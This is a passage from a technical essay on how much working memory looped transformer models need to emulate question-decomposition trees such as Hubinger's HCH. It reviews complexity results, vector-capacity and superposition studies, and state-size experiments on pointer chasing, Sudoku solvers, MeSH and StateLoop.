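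*Alignment proposals and complexity classes*, a 2020 post by Evan Hubinger, reaches PSPACE differently. He treats the human as an algorithm that can run any polynomial-time computation and assumes that training produces an optimal model. He then asks which problems the human could solve correctly with some strategy. In his "weak HCH", the copies exchange ordinary text of polynomial length.

In Hubinger's proof, each question contains the complete memory of a Turing machine. The human carries out one step of the machine, writes the new contents into a question and passes it to a copy. Each copy does the same until the machine is about to stop, when the last copy reports the result. The questions form a chain, with one subquestion per question. A loop could imitate the chain by replacing the old question with the new one in each iteration. Its state would need room for only one question, of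 polynomial length, but it might need exponentially many iterations, one for each step of the machine.

A polynomially long scratchpad wouldn't help here. Zhou and Lu point out that a model can solve only problems in P if it writes polynomially many tokens and keeps them all in context. Such a model has enough memory for Hubinger's chain but can't take enough steps.

Polynomial memory is enough for the general tree only if the tree's depth is polynomial. Later in 2020, Hubinger showed in *Weak HCH accesses EXP* that a much deeper tree can reach EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. Each question is about either the machine's state after i steps or the symbol j cells away from its reading head, so the questions no longer contain the machine's memory. The human answers a question about step i by asking about step i − 1.

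The number i can be as large as 2¹⁰⁰⁰ and still take only 1,000 bits to write. But the tree is then 2¹⁰⁰⁰ levels deep, and a depth-first schedule would have to store its place on a path of that length. The same questions also recur in different branches. If EXP is larger than PSPACE, which is likely but unproven, no method could evaluate every tree of this kind with polynomial memory, and a looped model would run out of both state and iterations.

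The length of messages matters too. Hubinger's strong HCH lets people pass pointers to texts of any length, which is enough to solve any computable problem. A pointer is short, but the text it points to still takes up space. Christiano's guess about what a ten-level tree could do relied on pointers, so a loop imitating that tree might need room for much more than the messages themselves.

Hubinger's proofs show what these systems could do with an optimal model, but a commenter on the 2020 post doubted that anyone could build one. The commenter argued that if physical machines can solve only problems in P, then safety arguments about the optimal model don't carry over to a model that people train. Another commenter replied that real models will fall short of the optimum, but that it is still useful to know what would happen at the optimum.

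A looped model with a polynomial-size state and polynomially many iterations can only solve problems in P. If P is smaller than PSPACE, the model can't match even HCH's root answer on some questions. Enlarging its state to any polynomial size won't change that unless it can also run for more than polynomially many iterations.

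## How many answers one hidden vector can hold and keep

Most memory estimates so far assume that a model can use every bit of its state. Premise 5 is that it can't, because a vector of a given width holds a limited number of usable answers. A vector of Ouro's width (2,048 numbers, or 32,768 bits) could nominally hold 163 answers of 200 bits each, the answer length in the example tree.

The vector could hold 163 answers only if the block treated a change in the last bit of any one of its numbers as a different answer. But the block multiplies and adds these numbers and rounds the results, so small differences get lost. The vector also has to record which question each answer belongs to and how far the model has got through the tree.

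Besides the vector's nominal bits, three quantities matter: how many bits a model can read back out of the vector, how many answers it can use in a computation in the same pass, and how many answers are still usable after further iterations.

### Reading text back out of a vector

Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, measured how much text a language model can recover from one vector. They froze the model's weights, placed a single trainable vector in front of a text, and adjusted the vector in up to 5,000 small steps to make the model predict the text. The longest length at which the model got more than 99 per cent of the tokens right was 1,568 tokens for Llama-3.1-8B, a Meta model with eight billion parameters, and 512 tokens for Llama-3.2-1B, whose vectors have the same width as Ouro's.

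The token count overstates what the vector contains, because a language model can guess many of the words in a book without help. Kuratov and colleagues therefore also measured how many bits of uncertainty about the text the vector removes. For Llama-3.2-1B, it removed about 2,120 bits for book passages and 2,265 bits for random words, although the model could recover only 316 tokens of random words. These figures are about 7 per cent of the nominal 32,768 bits, or roughly one bit per number in the vector. At that rate, a vector of this width would have room for 10 or 11 answers of 200 bits, instead of the 163 implied by its nominal capacity.

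That assumes the model can't guess any part of an answer. If the answers are ordinary English phrases, the weights supply much of the information. At about four characters per token, 512 tokens are about 2,000 characters, or 80 phrases of 25 characters each.

More vectors hold more text. Llama-3.2-1B recovered 7,168 tokens from 16 vectors, slightly less than 16 times as many as from one. At 2,120 bits per vector, the compressed loop's eight slots would hold about 17,000 bits, or 84 answers. That would be more than enough for a depth-first schedule, which holds at most 25 answers at once on the tree with twelve levels of splitting. A level-by-level schedule would exceed it even with six levels, because the bottom row has 729 answers.

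How much a model can recover from a vector depends on more than the vector's width. Pythia-1.4B, an older model with vectors of the same width, recovered only 793 bits from a vector when the text came from books. Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026), in *Progressive Cramming*, tested the effect of depth by cutting models down to their first few layers and briefly retraining them. Cut to one layer, Qwen3-8B recovered 119 tokens from a vector. It recovered 625 with eight layers and 774 with all 36. The researchers suggest that width stores the text and depth unpacks it. If so, a loop with a shallow block, such as the recurrent-depth model's four layers, may need several iterations to unpack a densely packed vector.

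Kuratov and colleagues optimised each vector separately for its text, which took 10 to 20 minutes on a powerful chip for the larger models and longer texts. The biggest difference in a looped model is that it has to write its answers into the vector in one pass through the block. According to Kuratov and colleagues, systems that use a trained network to compress text rarely get beyond ten tokens per vector if the model must recover the text exactly. That is about 40 characters, or one or two of the 25-character answers. Ten tokens is not a hard limit either, because most of these systems aim to save computation rather than to fill the vector. But the figure of 1,568 shows only that a suitable vector exists, not that a network can produce it as it runs.

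### Recovering a text without being able to use it

A vector can contain a text and still be of little use except for reciting it. Tarasov and colleagues first found a problem with the 99 per cent threshold. In the original test, the model sees the correct preceding tokens whenever it predicts the next one. With 1,568 tokens in the vector, Llama-3.1-8B predicted 99.96 per cent of them correctly under these conditions, but only 40 per cent on average when it had to continue from its own output. An error at the first or second token usually made everything after it wrong. They then built up the text one token at a time, moving on only when the model could reproduce everything so far. This gave an average of 1,438 tokens with no errors, so most of the measured capacity is real.

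They then tested whether a model could still do other tasks with such a vector in its input. On HellaSwag, a benchmark where the model picks the most likely of four continuations of a passage, Llama-3.1-8B scored 61.9 per cent with the passage alone and 40.8 per cent with the vector in front of it. Guessing gives 25 per cent. On MMLU, an exam-style benchmark, the model had to write out its answers, and with the vector it produced no valid ones. Using a random vector instead did little harm.

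When the researchers stopped the first several layers from attending to the vector, HellaSwag accuracy returned to normal, but the model could no longer recover the text. The vector appears to work by pushing these early layers into an unusual state in which they reproduce the text and do little else.

The model in these experiments had never learned to compute with such vectors, and the optimisation rewarded only recitation. A loop trained to combine its stored answers could do better. Even so, the number of answers a model can read back, 10 or 11, is not a reliable estimate of how many it can use.

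### More features than dimensions

A network can store a property, or feature, as a direction in the space of its vectors. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives "is written in French" and "mentions a dog" as examples. The vector is the sum of the directions of all features present, each multiplied by that feature's value. To read one feature, the network takes the inner product of the vector with that feature's direction.

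If all the directions are perpendicular, this returns the exact value. A vector of 2,048 numbers has only 2,048 mutually perpendicular directions, but has room for many more that are nearly perpendicular. Two random directions of length 1 in this space typically have an inner product with a magnitude of about 0.02, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical. A network stores features in superposition when it uses such directions to hold more features than the vector has dimensions.

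The drawback is interference. When the network reads one feature, it also picks up a little of every other feature present, which can be positive or negative. Suppose there are 20,000 possible features, each either 0 or 1, and the network counts a feature as present if the inner product is above 0.5. With 25 features present, the interference is typically around 0.11, and the network rarely makes a mistake. With 400 present, it is around 0.44, and the network would count more than 2,000 absent features as present. So superposition works well as long as only a few features are present at once.

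Features can cancel out completely. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, three features are stored as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. If only one feature is present, the network can recover its value exactly by treating negative readings as zero. But if all three are present in equal amounts, they add up to zero, which is the same vector as when none are present, so no method of reading can tell the two cases apart.

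The necessary width also depends on how the network reads the vector. Shi and colleagues compare two methods for recovering the k features present in a vector, out of many possible ones. A single linear step that works for every combination needs a width that grows almost as fast as k². Searching for the simplest combination of features that would produce the vector needs a width proportional only to k, apart from a logarithmic factor. A layer's attention and feed-forward network begin with linear steps, so a model that has to read its answers quickly may need the larger width.

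### A whole search in one vector

One vector can hold many partial results if each is simple enough. In *Reasoning by Superposition*, Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025) studied a model that uses a continuous chain of thought, which means that after each step it appends its last output vector to its input, where an ordinary model would append a word. The model gets a list of one-way links between nodes, a starting node and two candidate nodes, and must find which candidate is reachable from the start.

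Suppose the links are A → B, A → C and C → D, and the search starts at A. If each letter stands for the direction of that node, the first two thoughts are:

thought 1 = (A + B + C)/√3

thought 2 = (A + B + C + D)/√4

Each thought is the sum of all nodes reached so far, divided by a number that keeps the length of the vector at 1. The researchers prove that a transformer with two layers can produce these thoughts:

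1. The first layer copies the two ends of each link to one position.
2. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every link that starts at a node it already contains, and adds the nodes at the other ends.
3. A small network removes nodes whose weight is below a threshold, which clears away interference, and gives the rest equal weight.

At the end, the model compares the thought with the two candidates. The inner product of thought 2 is 1/2 with D and 0 with an unreachable node. The number of steps is at most the longest distance between two nodes in the graph. For a graph of n nodes, the best known method for a fixed-depth transformer that writes out its steps takes a number of steps proportional to n², though nobody has proved that so many are necessary.

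The construction needs wide vectors because it gives every token in the vocabulary its own perpendicular direction and reserves two more subspaces of the same size for the ends of the links. A graph with 1,000 nodes therefore needs vectors of more than 3,000 numbers. Despite the paper's title, this vector never stores more features than it has dimensions. Zhu, Hao and colleagues say that nearly perpendicular directions could make the vector more compact, but their theorem does not cover that case.

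They also trained a two-layer model with a width of 768 on problems that took three or four links to solve. Using thought vectors, it got nearly all the problems right. The same model with written steps got about 75 per cent right, and a 12-layer model with written steps got 83 per cent. Guessing would get 50 per cent. As predicted, the thought vectors were closer to the directions of reachable nodes than to those of other nodes. They were closest to the nodes on the correct path, probably because the training examples always showed that path. *Emergence of Superposition* (2025) analyses a simplified version of this training and finds that the model's tendency to follow any particular link stays bounded, so the model keeps several paths open.

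A set of reached nodes takes far fewer bits to store than a set of long answers. The set records only whether each node has been reached, so two paths that meet at the same node share one entry. Specifying which 13 of 1,000 nodes were reached takes about 97 bits, while storing 13 answers of 200 bits each takes 2,600.

A set also doesn't record which variable each value belongs to. In the example x = f(y, z), with y = 1 and z = 6, adding the directions for 1 and 6 gives the same vector for f(1, 6) and f(6, 1). The model needs one direction for "y is 1" and another for "z is 1". Thirteen answers with eight possible values each require 104 directions, 13 of them present at once, and these fit easily in a vector of 2,048 numbers.

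With 200-bit answers, the same approach would take 2²⁰⁰ directions per question, so the model would have to store each answer in pieces, for example with one direction per bit. But about half of the bits would be 1, which is far too many active features at once for superposition to help. If each bit gets its own perpendicular direction, a vector of 2,048 numbers holds ten answers, about as many as Kuratov and colleagues' vectors could hold for Llama-3.2-1B.

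### Computing with superposed features

Computing new features takes more neurons than representing them. In *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, Adler and Shavit (2024) proved that for a broad class of tasks, such as applying "and" or "or" to many pairs of features, a network that computes N features in superposition needs neurons at least proportional to √(N · log N) and parameters at least proportional to N · log N. Representing N features can take as few as log N neurons. Ignoring constant factors, computing a million features takes at least about 4,500 neurons and 20 million parameters, while representing them can take about 20 neurons.

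These bounds matter most for the level-by-level schedule, in which the block combines a whole row of answers at once. Even there, a single vector would run out of room for the answers before the block reached the bounds. In the tree with six levels of splitting, the second iteration produces 243 answers, or 48,600 bits, more than the nominal size of a vector of Ouro's width. The bound would allow 2,048 neurons to compute about 380,000 features, again ignoring constants.

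A depth-first schedule requires much less computation at once. When the state is fullest, it holds 13 answers, and the block combines only three of them. The block must leave the other ten unchanged, some of them for many iterations. For example, the state must keep the answer to the root's first subquestion while the model works through the other two branches. Each branch has 364 questions, so at one question per iteration the state must keep that answer for 728 iterations.

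### Passing answers across Ouro's loops

Trained looped models can carry an answer forward and use it, at least when they need only one at a time. In *Inside the Loop*, Sesodia, Sock and colleagues (2026) trained looped transformers on a task much like the permutation task, in which the model follows links around a cycle of 16 nodes. In a model with four layers repeated eight times, the nodes along the way became readable one after another over the iterations, although training never scored the model on them. Replacing part of the state with that of a run from a different starting node showed that the model relies on these nodes for its answer. Each new node can replace the last, so the model doesn't have to keep earlier nodes for later.

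*Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens* (Wang and Reid, 2026) examines what happens to an intermediate answer in the larger Ouro model. One prompt asks for the currency of the country shaped like a boot, so the intermediate answer is Italy. In the first of Ouro's four loops, the middle layers contain only concepts such as boots and shoes. From the second loop on, they contain the concept of Italy.

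Wang and Reid tested whether Italy passes directly from one loop to the next by estimating how small changes at one layer affect the state at a later layer. They averaged this effect over 1,000 passages of text to get a linear map between the two layers. Within a loop, the map carries Italy forward. But from the middle of the second loop to the middle of the third, Italy's component falls to about a tenth of its strength at the destination, and the map no longer separates Italy from unrelated concepts. The whole vector shrinks much less, to between 27 and 46 per cent.

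Yet Italy is present in the third loop. Wang and Reid attribute this to Ouro's training, which scored a next-token prediction at the end of every loop and so pushed the state there into a form from which the next token is easy to read. The next loop converts the state back into the representation its own layers use. Conclusions therefore pass between loops in a form close to output tokens, and the middle-layer vectors that represented them are lost.

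This could be a problem for emulating a tree, since most intermediate answers are not the next token the model has to output. Experiments that inserted a concept into Ouro's state also suggest a problem, because the researchers had to reinsert the concept in every remaining loop. Each loop tended to rebuild the original content.

However, the measurement at the loop boundary follows only one concept in one riddle, and an average linear map can miss information that crosses in a form that varies between prompts. Some information must cross the boundary or remain at the other token positions, because the model arrives at Italy again in the third loop.

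### A memory of about two iterations

Wang and Reid also tested the recurrent-depth model by Geiping and colleagues, which was not scored at every iteration during training. When they asked it for the capital of the country famous for sushi, Tokyo became readable in the second or third iteration and stayed readable through all sixteen.

The model receives the question again at every iteration, so this may not be long-term storage. When the researchers removed that input halfway through, the answer's median rank among all tokens fell from 11 to 2,749 within one iteration, and soon afterwards it was no better than chance. When they instead swapped in a question that differed by one word, the model switched to the new question's answer in all 30 cases, even when the swap came at the twelfth of the sixteen iterations.

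Wang and Reid conclude that the model keeps recomputing the answer from the input, and that its state alone holds the answer for about two iterations. Recomputing works for Tokyo because it takes only two or three iterations. An answer from a large branch might take hundreds of iterations, and the model would have to start again each time it lost the result.

Neither experiment shows how long a looped model could retain information with different training. The recurrent-depth model's training adjusted the weights using only about the last eight iterations of each run, so it did little to encourage retention for longer than that. Ordinary text also rarely requires a model to store an answer for hundreds of iterations.

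### When a stored answer stops working

Liang, Jin and Pan (2026), in *Beyond the Training Horizon*, trained small looped transformers on a task that does require long runs. Each input is a starting entity and a chain of relations, such as a person followed by "mother of" and "employer of". The model must apply the relations in order and name the final entity. The models had three layers and a width of 256. They were trained on inputs of up to 12 tokens, with feedback only on the final answer.

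One of the models received its input again at every iteration and ran for as many iterations as the input had tokens. It kept the current entity at the last position and applied one relation per iteration. On inputs of 30 tokens, its accuracy from the twelfth to the nineteenth relation was only 5.5 per cent. The researchers then ran the model on the first 20 tokens of the same chain and copied the state at the last position into the longer run at the same iteration, leaving the rest of the longer run's state unchanged. Accuracy on these steps rose to 83.6 per cent, so most of the errors came from the vector that carried the current entity.

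That vector had apparently deteriorated into a form that the block could no longer use. It had not run out of capacity, since 256 numbers at 16 bits each nominally hold 4,096 bits, far more than the model needs to identify one entity.

A second model shows this more directly. It received its input only once and stored each intermediate entity at the position of the relation that produced it. When the researchers copied a newly computed entity to a later position, the model's score for the correct next entity was 0.650. When they copied the same entity after more iterations, the score was 0.038, although a direct readout still identified the entity 96.9 per cent of the time. Adding one fixed vector to the older state raised the score to 0.698. The older state still held the entity, but without that vector the block mostly failed to use it to compute the next one.

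A depth-first schedule has to store answers and make them available again at the right moment, so this ageing would be a serious problem. One fixed vector reverses the ageing, which suggests that a model could learn to do the same, but these models did not.

The loop's record of its own progress also weakened in longer runs. In the first model, a relation's vector changes once the model has applied it. The difference between the "unused" and "used" forms, measured along one fixed direction, stayed near 28 up to the fifteenth relation but fell to 9.1 by the twenty-third. A tree would require a more complicated record of which branches are finished and which are still open.

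Errors like these tend to persist. The first model overwrites its current entity at every step, so it has no earlier version to return to. Liang and colleagues found no lasting recovery after a first mistake. If each step fails 1 per cent of the time and any mistake makes the root answer wrong, the 1,093-step depth-first schedule succeeds about once in 59,000 attempts. At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, it succeeds about one time in three.

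Small errors would not build up if the model rounded its state in every iteration, as the looped transformer by Ito and colleagues does. If rounding made each number either 0 or 1, a vector of Ouro's width would again hold ten answers of 200 bits.

Some models don't need to keep a full answer. Liang and colleagues also trained their models to calculate with remainders, where each step multiplies the current number by a given one, adds 1 and keeps the remainder after division by 50. If a later multiplier is 10, only the current number's remainder after division by 5 affects the result, so the model needs to distinguish only five possibilities instead of fifty. On such problems, some models gave correct final answers for inputs longer than those in training, even though many of the intermediate numbers were hard or impossible to read from their states. These models emulate the calculation in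 the weak sense, and a count based on full intermediate answers overestimates the memory they need.

Premise 5 is right that the usable number of answers is far below the nominal number. A reasonable estimate is that a model can read back ten 200-bit answers from a vector of Ouro's width, but nobody has measured how many a trained loop can combine or keep. In the experiments on long runs, loops failed while carrying a single answer, so a larger state would not necessarily have helped.

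## Experiments that change the size of the state

The most direct way to test whether a looped model's state is too small is to train the model with larger and smaller states. Zhang did this with compressed loops, in which the designer chooses the number of slots. Other teams have added state to a Sudoku solver and to looped language models. More state often helps in these experiments, but seldom because the smaller state had too few bits.

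### Following several chains at once

Zhang's first task is pointer chasing. Each of 16 cells points to one of the 16. The model gets k starting cells and has to name the cell that each one leads to after four hops. If cell 3 points to 9, 9 to 1, 1 to 12 and 12 to 5, the chain that starts at 3 ends at 5. A model that follows all k chains side by side has to hold k positions at once, much as a model working through a tree has to hold several pending answers.

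The compressed loops had between 1 and 16 slots of 64 numbers each and ran for 16 iterations. For comparison, Zhang trained a sequence-state loop, which has a vector at each of the 16 cells. Zhang trained each version ten times, with different random starting weights. An answer counted as right only if all k endpoints were right. The table gives mean accuracy in per cent.

| Chains (k) | 1 slot | 2 slots | 4 slots | 8 slots | 16 slots | Sequence-state loop |
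|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70 | 93 | 94 | 88 | 84 | 94 |
| 2 | 13 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 94 | 100 |
| 4 | 3 | 5 | 100 | 100 | 54 | 100 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 54 | 100 |

Loops with fewer slots than chains averaged 4.1 per cent accuracy. With two or four chains, accuracy rose to 100 per cent once there was one slot per chain. The increase is large and hardly varies between runs, so the number of slots clearly matters in these two cases.

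A loop with one slot could not follow two chains, even though a slot has enough bits to store more than two positions. Identifying one of 16 cells takes four bits. At 16 bits per number, a slot nominally holds 1,024 bits, enough for 256 positions. Even at one bit per number, roughly the rate that Kuratov and colleagues measured in much wider vectors, it would hold 16. Zhang acknowledges that the number of bits does not explain the limit and describes the slots as registers, each behaving as if it could track only one chain.

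The loops with one slot also had enough iterations to follow a few chains one after another. Two chains of four hops take 8 lookups, and four chains take 16, which is the number of iterations they had. A loop working this way would keep the first endpoint in its slot while it followed the second chain, as in a depth-first schedule. The loops did not learn this method in training. The experiment supports the claim that a loop needs enough slots, but it doesn't test whether extra iterations can make up for missing slots, because Zhang held the number of iterations at 16 throughout.

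The row for eight chains fits the register account badly. Loops with eight slots had one for every chain, but all ten runs scored 4 or 5 per cent. With 16 slots, the runs ranged from 11 to 99 per cent. Something other than a shortage of slots must have made the eight-slot loops fail, and it may also have made those with fewer slots fail.

The scoring may overstate how complete these failures were. If errors on different chains were independent, a model that got all eight endpoints right 4 per cent of the time would get each endpoint right about 67 per cent of the time.

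Extra slots could also lower accuracy. On four chains, it fell from 100 per cent with eight slots to 54 per cent with 16. Zhang's explanation is that a model with enough slots must still learn which slot should follow which chain, and training sometimes fails to find an arrangement that works.

Results from the sequence-state loop support this explanation. Its state is 16 vectors of 64 numbers, the same size as that of the compressed loop with 16 slots. On four and eight chains, it scored 100 per cent, while the compressed loop averaged 54 per cent. One likely reason is that each vector is assigned to a cell from the start, so the model never has to divide the chains among its vectors. Each vector can compute where its own cell leads. The model can then look up the endpoint for any starting cell, so eight chains are no harder than two.

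### Recalling pairs from a running summary

Zhang's second experiment measures how much state a model needs to remember a list. The model reads 8, 16 or 24 key-value pairs and then has to give the values for four of the keys. It uses gated linear attention and is not a looped transformer. Gated linear attention condenses everything read so far into a table of numbers and updates the table with each new token. The model can't go back to the list, so its state has to hold the pairs.

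Zhang varied the table's size by setting its one adjustable dimension to values from 4 to 128. With 24 pairs, mean accuracy over five runs rose steadily from 10 per cent at the smallest setting to 96 per cent at the largest. The table below shows the smallest setting at which a run reached 90 per cent.

| Pairs | Median setting | Range over five runs |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 4 to 16 |
| 16 | 32 | 16 to 64 |
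| 24 | 64 | 32 to 128 |

Three times as many pairs needed about eight times as much state. The exact ratio is unreliable because the ranges are wide and Zhang tested only settings that double each time. Still, the result suggests that a state with room for ten answers may not hold thirty when it is made three times as large.

The state also had to be far larger than the list. There were 64 possible symbols, so a pair takes at most 12 bits and 24 pairs take at most 288 bits. At a setting of 64, the table in one layer has on the order of 8,000 numbers.

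An ordinary transformer, whose attention can reread every pair, scored almost 100 per cent on all three lists. A simpler linear attention without the gate reached 98 per cent on 8 pairs but no more than 11 per cent on 16 or 24, even at its best setting. So how a model writes to its state can matter as much as the state's size. Zhang also cites earlier work showing that recall in recurrent models depends strongly on the learning rate, and these runs all used the same one.

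A looped model can reread its prompt, so this experiment is relevant mainly to the intermediate answers the model has worked out itself.

### Memory tokens in a Sudoku solver

In *Universal Transformers Need Memory*, Sapunov (2026) varied the size of the state in a looped model that solves Sudokus. The model has a single layer, 3.2 million parameters and a vector of 512 numbers at each of the 81 cells. It also has memory tokens, which are extra vectors that start out the same for every puzzle and that the model can change at every step. They work much like the blank tokens in the theorems on padding, except that their starting values are learned in training.

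The model runs for at most 18 steps. At each step, a small component called the router estimates whether each position should stop, and the output is a weighted average over the steps. Sapunov trained the model on 3.83 million puzzles from Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus with 17 to 24 digits filled in. A puzzle counted as solved only if the model filled in every cell correctly.

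| Memory tokens | Puzzles solved in three runs (%) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.3, 2.6, 2.7 |
| 4 | 55.5, 55.8, 5.4 |
| 8 | 56.6, 57.7, 57.9 |
| 16 | 57.7, 56.5, 56.6 |
| 32 | 57.4, 57.4, 54.4 |
| 64 | 56.7, 54.9, 4.5 |

The model failed in every run without memory tokens and succeeded in every run with 8 to 32 of them. With 4 or 64 tokens, one run in three failed. Sapunov suggests that 64 tokens draw too much attention away from the cells.

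The state at the model's 81 cells has a nominal 663,552 bits, and a completed grid takes fewer than 260, so the model without memory tokens probably didn't run out of room. Eight memory tokens add 65,536 bits, or about 10 per cent, and the extra bits alone can't explain a rise from 2.5 to 57 per cent. The memory tokens more likely help because they don't belong to any cell, so the model can use them for information about the puzzle as a whole.

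Sapunov's analysis of attention in a model with 16 memory tokens fits this reading. By the last step, some of the model's eight attention heads had specialised. In one head, 34 per cent of the cells' attention went to the memory tokens. In two others, almost none did, and the heads instead connected cells related by the rules of Sudoku, such as those in the same column. However, attention weights do not show what the memory tokens contain, and Sapunov did not test this.

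In an early version of the experiment, a training problem could have been mistaken for a lack of memory. Sapunov set the router's initial stopping probability to about 50 per cent per step. The model learned to stop after only a few steps, and only 4 of 13 runs exceeded 20 per cent accuracy. With eight memory tokens, all three runs scored below 8 per cent, which would have suggested that eight were too few. When the initial probability was 5 per cent instead, the same model with eight tokens reached 57 per cent accuracy. The model without memory tokens still failed, and according to Sapunov it also failed when it had to run for a fixed number of steps.

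### More memory tokens, fewer steps

Sapunov also added a small penalty for each step during training so that the model would learn to stop early. This makes it possible to compare how many steps the model uses with more or less memory.

| Memory tokens | Mean steps | Puzzles solved (%) | Positions × steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 11.60 | 57.1 | 1,032 |
| 16 | 11.50 | 58.0 | 1,116 |
| 32 | 10.29 | 56.9 | 1,163 |
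| 64 | 8.25 | 54.9 | 1,196 |

With more memory tokens, the model stopped after fewer steps and solved about as many puzzles, though slightly fewer with 64 tokens. This tradeoff between memory and steps is expected from the schedules for a tree. Total computation did not fall, because each step processed more positions.

The evidence for a tradeoff between state size and number of steps is weak. Each row comes from a single run, and the run with 64 tokens used smaller training batches than the others. Going from 8 to 16 tokens reduced the number of steps by only a tenth of a step. Without the penalty, the models with 8, 16 and 32 tokens used almost all of their 18 steps.

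In another test, Sapunov kept the state the same size and changed only the number of steps. A model trained with the penalty solved 52 per cent of the puzzles after the usual 18 steps and 66 per cent after 36, but fell to 64 per cent with still more steps. Other models gained 4 to 6 percentage points from running longer. Once the solver had enough memory tokens to work at all, enlarging the state with more tokens did not improve its accuracy, but running more steps did.

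### Sudoku without memory tokens

Other looped models solve the same kind of Sudoku without memory tokens. Jolicoeur-Martineau's Tiny Recursive Model scores 87.4 per cent in its best version, which has no attention, and 74.7 per cent with attention. It learned from only 1,000 puzzles and rearranged copies of them. When Sapunov trained his own model this way, it solved nearly all the training puzzles but only 6 to 8 per cent of new ones.

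The Tiny Recursive Model is a simpler version of the Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which Wang and colleagues introduced in 2025. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model has two four-layer networks, a slow one for planning and a fast one for detailed calculation. Each network has its own vector at every cell. The Tiny Recursive Model replaces both networks with a single one and has 5 to 7 million parameters instead of 27 million.

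Its two vectors per cell hold much more state than a few memory tokens, so they could have provided the needed room instead. But Sapunov also lists the Universal Reasoning Model by Gao and colleagues, which scores 77.6 per cent with only one vector per cell and no memory tokens. That model has 27.3 million parameters, and its feed-forward layers mix information from neighbouring positions. A single vector per cell is therefore enough for these puzzles in a model with other strengths.

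The 16 extra positions in the Sudoku version of the Tiny Recursive Model may serve as something like memory tokens. Sapunov points out that the model receives only the same fixed label as input at these positions at every step. But its state also includes these positions, so the model could use them for working memory.

The models also differ in their training. The Tiny Recursive Model gets feedback on its proposed solution after each of up to 16 rounds, while Sapunov's model gets feedback only on its final output. With so many differences, we can't learn much about the effect of state size by comparing their scores. Changing the state within one design gives cleaner evidence, and the results are mixed. Removing one of the Tiny Recursive Model's two vectors lowered its accuracy, but Glass and colleagues later built a one-vector version that did better than the original.

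Sapunov accepts that only his minimal design needs memory tokens. He argues that every successful looped model compensates somehow for its narrow state, whether with extra vectors, special layers, or even a large number of parameters combined with long training. This claim is so broad that it is hard to test, because almost any improvement to a model would count in its favour.

### One state for lasting and passing information

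Yu, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue in *MeSH* that the single vector per token in a looped language model has to both preserve information from the input for later iterations and serve as the workspace for the current one. If a number in the vector holds information that later iterations will need, the block can't freely overwrite it.

Yu and colleagues looked for signs of this conflict in a language model of the 410-million-parameter class that runs its shared block three times. The first iteration changed the state a lot, and the next two hardly changed it. The states after these iterations varied along far fewer directions than the state that entered the loop. Yu and colleagues interpret this as a compromise in which the model settles on a few features that survive repeated processing.

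A state that uses few directions nominally has spare room, so these measurements don't show that it was full. They may equally mean that the model hadn't learned to do anything useful in the later iterations. Yu and colleagues identify this as a second problem, which they attribute to the shared block having no direct information about which iteration it is in.

Their remedy, MeSH, gives the model a buffer of several slots. Unlike the slots of a compressed loop, each of these holds a vector for every token, so five slots have about five times the state of an ordinary looped model. An iteration has three stages:

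1. The shared block processes the current state.
2. A small write router decides, for each token, how much of the result to add to each slot.
3. A read router mixes the contents of the slots into the state for the next iteration.

The routers have separate weights for each iteration, so they can store an early result in one slot and a later result in another.

Yu and colleagues trained models on 250 billion tokens of text and measured their perplexity, which is how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain as if it had to choose among eight equally likely tokens, so lower is better. The looped models ran their shared block twice and stored about a third fewer parameters, not counting word embeddings, than the ordinary models of the same depth.

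| Model size | Ordinary model | Looped model | Looped model with MeSH |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 11.31 | 11.79 | 11.37 |
| 410 million | 9.07 | 9.31 | 9.09 |
| 1.4 billion | 7.44 | 7.63 | 7.39 |
| 2.8 billion | not trained | 6.90 | 6.70 |
| 6.9 billion | not trained | 6.29 | 6.09 |

MeSH also raised average accuracy on a set of language and knowledge tests. At 1.4 billion parameters, the plain loop scored 48.9 per cent, the ordinary model 49.5 and the loop with MeSH 50.6. At 6.9 billion, MeSH raised the loop's score from 56.7 to 58.8 per cent.

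The buffer clearly helped, but several results suggest that the amount of state was not the main reason. At 410 million parameters, perplexity was 9.12 with three slots, 9.09 with five and 9.11 with six, so doubling the buffer made almost no difference. However, with only two iterations, there was little to store.

MeSH also improved a model without a loop. When Yu and colleagues added the buffer between the blocks of the ordinary 1.4-billion-parameter model, perplexity fell from 7.44 to 7.26, an improvement about three quarters as large as the looped model's. The buffer gives the ordinary model's later layers access to the results of much earlier ones, and it may do much the same in the loop.

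### A second vector for every token

Song, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *StateLoop*, ran a more precise test. Their model carries one additional vector per token from iteration to iteration. After each pass through the shared block, a gate decides separately for every number in this vector how much of the old value to keep:

new value = g × old value + (1 − g) × value from the block

When g is close to 1, the number barely changes, and when g is close to 0, the model overwrites it. The next iteration takes in the result along with the block's ordinary output. Unlike MeSH, the design uses the same weights for this update in every iteration.

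At 1.4 billion parameters and four iterations, adding the second vector doubled the state from 32,768 to 65,536 nominal bits per token. Perplexity fell from 7.79 to 7.61, and average accuracy on eight tests rose from 53.3 to 54.3 per cent. Widening the ordinary layers instead added more parameters than the second vector did but lowered perplexity only to 7.75. Song and colleagues also trained a MeSH model for comparison, which reached only 7.74 even though its buffer held several vectors per token. However, the MeSH model looped only its middle layers, so the size of the state was not the only difference between the models.

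The most informative comparison is between two seven-iteration models that both have the second vector and the same number of parameters, 410 million. One model keeps the vector's old value from iteration to iteration, while in the other, Song and colleagues reset it to zero before every update so that it carries nothing forward.

| Model | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| Plain loop | 9.34 |
| Second vector, reset at every iteration | 9.25 |
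| Second vector, carried forward | 9.04 |

Carrying information forward accounts for 0.21 of the total improvement of 0.30, and the extra machinery for only 0.09. This is the best evidence so far that a looped language model benefits from additional recurrent state itself.

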